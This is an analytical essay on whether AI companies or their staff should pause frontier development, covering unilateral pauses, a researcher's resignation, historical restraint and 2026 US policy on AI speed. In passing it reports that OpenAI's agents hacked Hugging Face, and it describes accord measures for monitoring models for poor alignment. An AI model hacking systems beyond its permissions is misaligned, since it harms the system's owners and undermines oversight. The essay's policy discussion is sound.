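| Chance of avoiding catastrophe without a pause | Cost of losing the lead | Increase in the chance of a pause that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
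| 10% | 5 points | 5.3 points |

In the second row, the company would have to double the chance of a global pause, from 10% to 20%, which is a lot to expect of one company. In the third row, it would hardly have to raise that chance, because its lead was worth so little. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, as in the last row, has less reason to protect Plan C, because a pause would improve humanity's chances much more.

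One employee has only a tiny effect on either plan, so the decision depends on the ratio between the two effects. Given the figures in the first three rows, quitting helps if it raises the chance of a pause more than about 2.25 times as much as it weakens Plan C.

### Whether there would be a lead to spend

In late 2026 no careful company had much of a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level, so if only Anthropic counts as careful, it had almost no time to pause before falling behind. If both count, they led xAI by perhaps three to seven months and the best open-weight developers by about four. Google DeepMind would have to join the pause, or it could catch up before the others did.

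A joint lead might last longer than those figures suggest, because followers get part of their speed from copying and couldn't train on the output of an unreleased model. But they could still steal the model, and the plan requires keeping the world's most dangerous models unreleased for months while rivals know they exist.

Trying to get further ahead also has a downside. Suppose a careful company pushes hard and reaches the brink of superintelligence six months sooner than it otherwise would have, and its rivals, by copying it and spending more, get there four months sooner. The company's lead grows by two months, but careless companies get the technology four months earlier. The company has also given up six months of safety work before the brink for two more months of it at the brink, which is a good trade only if a month of work there is worth more than three months before it. That is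 possible, since OpenAI says its best safety work has come from its most capable models, but nobody has measured it.

The company must also recognise when it has reached the brink. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge how risky a system is, and the ability to hold capabilities back. He works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Plan C postpones most of the holding back until the last moment, so it depends heavily on the company's ability to judge risk. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, because it couldn't tell from its tests whether its models had crossed its own danger thresholds.

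Finally, the company has to stop when stopping is most expensive, because it would have the most valuable product ever made, large computing bills and a rival a few months behind. If its lead is four months, and it has an even chance of recognising the brink in time and then an even chance of stopping, Plan C would yield an average of one month of safety work. Alexander lists making sure that companies will use up their lead among Plan C's requirements, and he has accepted some risk that they won't agree on a pause.

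### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that Alexander chose the weakest version of his opponents' view and admits as much deep into his essay. In Irving's stronger version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research too. It moves the affected staff to alignment or products instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training.

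The company would decide for itself what counts as a pause. Irving thinks this makes pausing alone much easier than pausing together, because the company can draw the line between its existing teams and avoid disrupting the rest of its work. It would say from the start that it wants to adapt the definition with other companies and governments, so that their definitions could gradually become compatible with its own.

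This answers much of Alexander's objection. The company would keep its staff and customers, so it could return to Plan C if nobody followed, but it would lose some of its lead while waiting. Suppose it pauses for two months, loses two months of lead if its rivals ignore it, and gains a twelve-month joint pause if they follow. If a month of lead is worth the same as a month of joint pause, the pause is worthwhile when the chance that they follow is above one in seven. If a month of lead on the brink is worth three months of joint pause now, as Alexander might say, the chance has to be above one in three.

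Those odds may be hard to reach. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only somewhat when one company nearly stops its research, and OpenAI didn't immediately match Anthropic's delay. But neither case quite tests Irving's proposal, which is an invitation to stop that expires if nobody accepts it. The rivals in Gan's model are responding to a slower competitor, and Anthropic's delay was not that kind of invitation.

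Alexander and Irving also disagree about what companies can be persuaded to do. Irving says it isn't always easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause alone, even though the conditional promise is less risky for the company. To keep that promise, the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and he says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. The conditional promise in Anthropic's safety policy has the same problem.

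Irving's plan needs a similar judgment, but after the company has stopped, when it has to decide whether enough others have followed. Its investors will be pressing it to resume, so it is unlikely to wait too long and might well give up too early.

### Who has to prove what

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks Alexander has the default wrong, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to carry on. He accepts that a global pause may well not happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives involve Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point, but thinks it applies to the world as a whole and doesn't follow for each company or employee. If every careful person in the industry left, it would hurt Plan C. If a few more of them left and explained why, he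 expects both plans would benefit, though he isn't sure whether this would help or hurt Plan C.

If he is right about those few, d in the formula is negative for them and there is no trade-off. Leaving could help Plan C by warning the remaining staff, or by making executives more willing to use up a lead. But it could also hurt Plan C, because the people who leave over safety are the ones most likely to insist that their company stop on the brink. If the company replaces them from the general pool of applicants, fewer of the new hires will insist on this.

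The burden of proof matters most when the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. The inputs to the formula are guesses, so someone could honestly arrive at either answer. In that case, Mowshowitz would have them stop. Alexander could reply that leaving the frontier to the careless also puts other people's lives at risk, so neither choice should be the default. Most people treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one, which favours Mowshowitz, but fewer would hold to this if the difference in risk were large. Mowshowitz says he doesn't judge acts by rules, but he still finds it wrong by such rules to race to superintelligence under these conditions.

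He also says that the practical differences are smaller than they look. Both men support a global pause, and neither wants to stop preparing for the possibility that it fails. Herd and cousin_it (2026) suggest in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that discussion can resolve some of the disagreement. They exchanged private statements about where to put money and effort, revised them in response to each other, and ended up agreeing on much more than before.

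### If every side believes it has to win

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that he had admired Alexander since he was a teenager and that Plan C was the opposite of what Alexander had taught him. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares the plan to an openly jingoistic tweet by an American technology entrepreneur. He says Alexander's version is wiser in tone but makes the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good side, and so we should build it first.

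Buterin's test is whether the world would be better if everyone treated others this way. He takes the idea partly from an old essay by Alexander about "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for people who are right. Honest debate is asymmetric because true claims are easier to support, while violence works equally well for either side. By this standard, a lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, since it gives the same power to whoever has it.

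Plan C is risky when several developers each believe they are the careful one. If they all carry out its first step and try to get ahead, their efforts cancel out, nobody gains a lead, and superintelligence arrives sooner than if none of them had tried. Something like this has already happened. OpenAI's founders set out to beat Google, and xAI's founder set out to beat OpenAI. Buterin adds that both sides of a conflict can have good reason to think they are right, and that they may ruin the world if neither shows the other mercy. He has some sympathy for Chinese developers of open-weight models, who appear in Plan C mainly as rivals to stay ahead of.

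Buterin's argument is a strong objection to a plan that many parties can adopt at once, but it doesn't settle what the most careful company should do. A rule such as "race only if you really are much more careful than the rest" would be harmless if companies applied it correctly, since at most one of them would race. But each company decides for itself whether it qualifies. The argument therefore supports asking outsiders to decide which companies count as careful, and nobody in Plan C has that job.

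### Alexander's analogies and Pace's

Alexander replied that he favours bargains from which everyone gains, and that he had said so many times. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. What he rejects is the idea that when a bargain fails, people should press the better side to surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes four comparisons from the reply:

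- Alexander thinks both American parties are full of bad people, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out.
- War is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs.
- He thinks Twitter is terrible, but he stays on it, because otherwise bad people would dominate the public square.

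He grants that none of these comparisons is perfect. In most of them, the lesser evil doesn't itself threaten to cause the disaster. A vote for the Democrats can't bring about a Republican victory, but a careful company could build the AI that kills everyone. Nuclear weapons are the closest match because they endanger their owner too, but a country can keep them without using them, whereas Plan C ends with a release.

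Pace's own three comparisons include the danger. In the first, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In the second, a country races to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, on the grounds that a worse country is doing so. In the third, the founders of a deadly social network hope to attract everyone alive and then make it safe.

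The militia and stockpile cases concern what a government should do after it has dealt with the worse offender, but Plan C is for a world in which no government does so. The two cases are therefore good arguments for a common rule that spares nobody, which Alexander also wants, but weaker arguments about what a company should do without one. Pace's last example is closer to an employee's choice. A company that worked on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device like its competitor's, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety", and its employees have to decide whether to stay.

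Much depends on how big a difference "slightly" means. If a careless company's AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful company's has a 49% chance, helping the careful one is hard to defend with either man's comparisons. If the careful company's AI has a 10% chance, Alexander's comparisons make more sense, though outsiders might still ask who gave the company permission to take that risk. Neither man's comparisons help decide which figure is closer to the truth.

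### What one resignation did

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September is the best recent case for judging what one departure can do. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining and spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but didn't call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

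Coxon's resignation must have had a tiny direct effect on the speed of AI progress. If he was one of 500 equally productive people advancing the frontier (an invented number), and others made up 80% of his work, a year's progress would take about three and a half hours longer without him. But if the publicity raised the chance of a five-year halt by even one in 12,000, it added more expected delay than his absence did. The case for resigning to slow AI therefore depends almost entirely on how the resignation changes what other people do.

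His post had more than 115 million views a day later, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The Associated Press covered the resignation that day in a story MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In India, Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* credited him with reigniting the debate over whether AI threatens human existence.

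People may have believed Coxon partly because leaving cost him money. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Someone who privately thought the danger was exaggerated would probably have waited another two months. He still had shares in OpenAI, but had criticised it just as harshly.

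Coxon's account was less dramatic than the headlines. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead. Coxon had worked at both leading companies, so his testimony is useful evidence about the beliefs that drive a race.

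Other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety before Coxon and attracted far less attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing. People had been warning about AI risk for years with little public response. By September, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and the company's models had solved a famous problem about fluid flow, so many people outside the industry had already begun to wonder whether they should care when Coxon posted about what looked like one more departure.

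If Lambert is right, Coxon's resignation is a poor guide to the effect of the next one. An employee deciding whether to leave should consider the average departure, and most departures go unnoticed. Later resignations could also have less effect because the public has already heard the message, or more if several people left together. Mowshowitz is nevertheless confident, and one heading in his reply to Alexander is "People Quitting Major Labs While Raising Alarms Obviously Works". Doing so clearly drew attention in September.

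A political effect is much harder to trace. The White House accord on safety controls and Amodei's first essay calling for the industry to slow down both date from the same month. But the summer's break-ins and the July letter on pacing had already put both subjects on the agenda, so the timing doesn't show that Coxon caused either. The accord also didn't address the companies' speed, which was his main complaint.

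Some advocates of a pause worry that an alarmed public could push governments into bad rules. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks they worry too much. She argues that involving the public isn't very dangerous, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down unintentionally, which does little harm compared with failing to stop a dangerous system. She also thinks a world that stopped AI development would be very unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. Alexander, according to Mowshowitz's summary, believes that SURA reduces even the chance of a global pause. If Grace is right, something other than public overreaction would have to cause that reduction.

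Inside Anthropic, the clearest response to Coxon's resignation came from Hubinger, the head of alignment research, who stayed. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". Nothing suggests that the resignation changed the training schedule. Almost three months later, Anthropic did delay its next model, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

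SURA's hardest demand is that safety researchers quit as well, and Coxon's departure doesn't test that either. He worked on pretraining, so his leaving took nobody away from alignment and, if anything, slowed capabilities. If Hubinger had left instead, the news might have been bigger, and Anthropic would have lost the person in charge of the work that Plan C depends on.

### The facts in dispute

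Alexander and most of his critics want the same global pause. Whether a company or an employee should stop without one depends largely on facts that they estimate differently:

- **How much a stop would raise the chance of a global pause.** Alexander thinks very little, and Mowshowitz thinks resignations help. Records of what moved officials after September would be better evidence than the number of views.
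- **Whether rivals would follow.** Irving's plan depends on this, and a company could find out by trying it for a few months.
- **How large a lead careful companies will have near superintelligence.** Outsiders can't estimate this well from public models, because the lead that matters is between internal ones.
- **Whether those companies would recognise the moment and stop.** A company could make this more believable by stating in advance which results would make it stop and letting an outside evaluator check them.
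- **How much a few months of late safety work would achieve.** Mowshowitz thinks alignment in a race could be close to hopeless or very achievable. If it is hopeless, there is little reason to protect a lead.
- **How soon the danger will arrive.** If Decker is right that it is at least three years away, a company that pauses briefly has time to recover its lead. If it is much closer, a company that gives up its lead now may never get it back.

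## Whether agreements and laws can slow the whole field

A common rule would bind a company's rivals too, which removes the main objection to stopping alone. If competition sets the pace of AI, a common rule should also change that pace. In Gan's model, the ideal rule makes takeoff last almost four times as long. But people would first have to agree on a rule and enforce it.

### Technologies that people slowed down

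Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists about ten valuable technologies that she thinks people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. She also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

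A list like this can't show how often restraint works. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, so historians probably miss many cases. Cost, more than caution, may also have limited some of the listed technologies, arguably including nuclear power. Individual cases are more useful because they show what made restraint possible.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried about creating a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health made similar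 precautions a condition of its grants in 1976, then loosened them over the next few years as the work turned out to be safer than people had feared.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted about seven months and barely delayed the industry. Genentech opened in 1976 and had bacteria making human insulin two years later. It used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines that followed the moratorium restricted much less than genes from human cells. A Harvard team that wanted to use the human gene had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England to get strict enough containment. The rules changed how groups competed to make insulin, and perhaps which one succeeded first, but they didn't stop the competition.

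Berg's group acted when the field was small and most of it depended on government grants. Nobody had a product to sell yet, whereas Anthropic alone has committed almost $900 billion to future spending. But governments saw a military use for the new methods. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's size only after one of its scientists defected in 1989.

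Restraint has lasted much longer with human cloning. In 1997, Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only live birth from 277 attempts. Many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has proved that they cloned one, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. Grace considers human reproductive technology notable because countries held back without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive. China imprisoned one of its own scientists after he edited the genes of babies.

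Restrictions on human cloning have held, but few people want a clone, and most find the idea repugnant. A country that tried cloning would also wait decades for any advantage, as the founders of Mechanize argued. Detection had little to do with the restrictions' success, since a cloned child looks like any other child. AI already earns its makers billions of dollars a month, and customers like it, so people would be far more tempted to break a rule restricting it.

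| | Profit at the time | Military value | Detecting a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Mostly in the future | Real, and pursued in secret | Hard |
| Human cloning | Small | Little, and decades away | Hard unless somebody boasts |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very large | Probably very large | Easier for huge data centres, hard for research inside them |

One country's rule can sometimes slow a field everywhere. Grace reports that the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Companies could have run trials elsewhere, but no licensed vaccine existed when the ban ended. Most frontier AI companies are American, so an American rule might also have effects abroad. The case also warns that a rule can outlast the reasons for it and do great harm.

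*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* concedes that analogies to past restraint are imperfect, but takes those cases as proof that building AGI is a choice and that no physical law makes it inevitable. The cases do prove that people can slow a valuable technology, but none of them involved a technology with as much money already invested in it as AI has.

Grace also sees a reason for hope that doesn't depend on treaties. She points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because people understand that it would do them no good. Building an AI that would probably kill its makers is no more profitable than eating sand, and companies would stop once they believed their AI was that dangerous. Their leaders don't currently believe this. Amodei, for example, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

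### What employees and executives asked for

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI deliberately. They didn't ask any company to slow down. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

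John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That has some value in a stag hunt, where each player benefits from cooperating only if the others do too. A company can easily praise restraint without meaning it, but one that planned to race in secret would have little reason to want better tools for checking on its competitors.

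OpenAI and Anthropic used their official accounts to endorse the letter asking the US government to regulate the speed of AI development, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed it, Zuckerberg objected the same day that talk of doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous. By contrast, the 2023 call for a six-month pause came mostly from people outside the leading companies.

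The heads of the companies have made similar requests. Two weeks before the letter, Huxiu reports, Hassabis proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. According to Axios, Altman told reporters the day after the letter came out that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down and admit outside evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments to help govern the pace, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Musk voiced support for pacing too. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

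None of these statements bound anyone. They do make it harder for the companies to argue later that a speed limit would be absurd.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor should each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should oversee this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

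A company could do everything on this list and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The accord also has no legal penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), his vice president also preferred working with them to regulating them. The Chinese developers and Safe Superintelligence didn't sign the accord.

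The signatories disagreed about what should follow the accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

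The auditors could still affect how fast AI develops. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether a company is using its newest model to design the next one. Someone inside the company has to check that. If Congress ever limits how fast companies may develop AI, it will need auditors like these to enforce the limit.

### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

Amodei set out five principles for legislation in his November essay:

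1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency can make the wait much longer.
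5. The law paces the frontier itself.

Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Only the last two principles deal directly with speed. Lifland likes the waiting period but would make it longer. Amodei favours holding back models that reach certain levels of capability until safety has caught up. Lifland thinks regulators can't yet judge that reliably, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap would restrict harmless research as well as dangerous research.

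Six weeks before the essay, the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic may have changed its mind by November, or it may have thought nothing stronger could pass. The bills its lobbyists support next year will be better evidence of its position than either document.

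The FRONTIER Act, the bill Hashim preferred, changed a lot in six months. In June two of its eventual sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version Obernolte introduced on 23 July set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its requirements depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

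By December Trahan had a revised version, and other lawmakers had put forward two stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

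| Measure | Whom it binds | Whether it limits speed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody | No, but it asks for tools that could |
| White House accord | Six companies, morally | No |
| Amodei's principles | American frontier companies, if enacted | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | American frontier companies, if enacted | Only when the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | The same, if enacted | It can delay releases, but research could continue |
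| SAFE AI Act | The same, if enacted | Yes, if the regulator uses its power |

No measure in the table binds every competitor. An American law could keep a Chinese company's products out of the country but couldn't stop the company from training models in China. Still, a law that covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would remove most of each company's reason to hurry, because they are one another's closest rivals. But 18 months is a long time to wait for such a law, since the whole takeoff period in the AI Futures Project's example lasts that long.

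Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer, but none is law, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to try harder to pass AI laws but to get a cool response from the White House. States could act in the meantime, and Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, thinks they have a moral duty to act if Congress doesn't. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so that state alone could regulate much of the industry.

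### China and secret development

The usual objection to an American speed limit on AI development is that China would overtake the United States. The American lead is only months, so a limit that lasted for years would use it up unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Some would, because they move faster by copying American models. Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on the export and security of chips.

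Lifland thinks this would produce a short delay at most. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, so making the risk very small probably requires an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This is Irving's plan applied to a country, and somebody would again have to decide when the other side had refused.

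According to Amodei's essay, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not itself slow development, but governments that agreed to a limit would need some such channel to ask about suspected violations. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent work on international law for AI.

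A government might also sign an agreement and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. AI is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, since Epoch AI could estimate the number of chips in a Chinese data centre from satellite images. That advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number by two thirds each year. It would take about 11,000 chips after two years and about 1,200 after four, which would fit in an ordinary building. Limits on training alone would therefore get harder to enforce every year. Limiting research too would help by slowing the search for better methods.

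A rule can be worth having even if some projects evade it. Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, and a regulation that can't stop every dangerous project as worthless. If a secret project has a tenth of the chips and can't hire openly, it will probably take much longer than the companies would have taken in an open race. Whether that delay is enough depends on how those who follow the rule use the time.

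### Antitrust law and the companies already in front

If AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A joint promise to delay new models closely resembles such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a legal defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

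Congress can avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims, as they did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody has tested whether that defence would cover an agreement to slow AI development. Suspicion of agreements between competitors is reasonable here too, because the pace that suits the companies best may not suit their customers.

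Critics also complain that the leading companies want regulation to protect themselves. Huxiu reports that some critics of the July letter saw it as an attempt by leaders who had fallen behind to change the rules, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. The complaint is stronger against rules that cost every developer the same amount. An audit costing $20 million a year (an invented figure) would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its present pace, but 2% of the first billion dollars that Safe Superintelligence raised. This is a good reason to adjust such requirements to a developer's size, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did.

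A waiting period holds back the leading company and lets others catch up, because it applies only to models that are significantly more capable. A leader that supports one is therefore giving up some of its advantage. Requiring a licence to release models could do more to protect the leaders, especially if officials learned to trust the companies they already knew.

### What delay would cost

Slowing AI would also delay medical advances. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The people who would benefit from faster progress deserve as much consideration as the people a catastrophe would kill, and the harms of delay and catastrophe can be roughly compared.

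About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.3 billion are alive. Suppose powerful AI would prevent a fraction m of those deaths from the moment it arrived. A year's delay costs 60 million × m lives. If the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by v, it saves 8.3 billion × v lives on average. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

v > 0.0072 × m

Even if AI would immediately prevent every death, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold is 0.07 points. In the earlier example, a year of preparation lowers the risk by four points, well above both thresholds. The comparison leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and any benefits AI might bring besides preventing deaths, which would weaken it.

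This supports a delay of limited length. The first year of extra safety work probably achieves more than the twentieth, and eventually another year would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay. Someone who doubts that the companies would learn anything useful in the extra time should oppose even the first year. The strep A ban suggests that a speed limit should expire unless lawmakers renew it, though companies could then wait for it to expire.

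### Whether individuals brought these measures about

A person who can't slow AI directly can still affect its pace if signatures, testimony or lobbying can produce a common rule. The events of 2026 give this some support, but the July letter deserves less credit than its timing suggests. OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter appeared, and Huxiu describes that as the trigger. Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act five days before. The accord's wording about models that hack other systems is also closer to the summer's incidents than to anything in the letter.

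Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, so this wasn't simply employees pushing reluctant employers. By December no government had created the international tools requested in the letter.

By a rough calculation, the average signature might achieve very little. Suppose the letter added one percentage point to the chance of a rule that delays powerful AI by a year. That adds 3.65 days to the expected delay, or about four and a half minutes for each of the 1,171 signatories. By the earlier estimate, a typical researcher who resigned would slow a year's progress by three and a half hours. But signers give up almost nothing, and some signatures mattered more than others. An official who ignored a thousand engineers might listen if the chief scientists of competing companies asked for the same thing.

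The clearest change was in Congress, where the leading proposals went from overriding state laws in June to leaving stronger state laws in place in December. In September a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and respect for state laws. By December the hacking incidents had also alarmed people, Coxon had resigned, and voters had given Democrats control of Congress in the November election. Any of these could have influenced the sponsors, and the election probably mattered a lot. Records of what the sponsors' staff read and whom they met would help separate the causes.

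Individuals may have more influence over what a rule contains than over whether there is one. Three serious bills were proposed, so Congress would still have had something to debate if any one sponsor had not put one forward. But only the draft by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and another author might have left that power out. Anthropic's leaked draft shows that the same kind of influence can weaken a rule.

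Trump had more influence over the form of the accord than anyone else. The companies would have competed just as hard under another president, and several of their leaders were asking for limits, but he wanted self-policing, so they signed an accord that relied on it. He could also veto whatever the new Congress passes, and an override would take two thirds of both chambers. Until January 2029, his opinion could therefore decide whether federal law limits how fast American companies develop AI.
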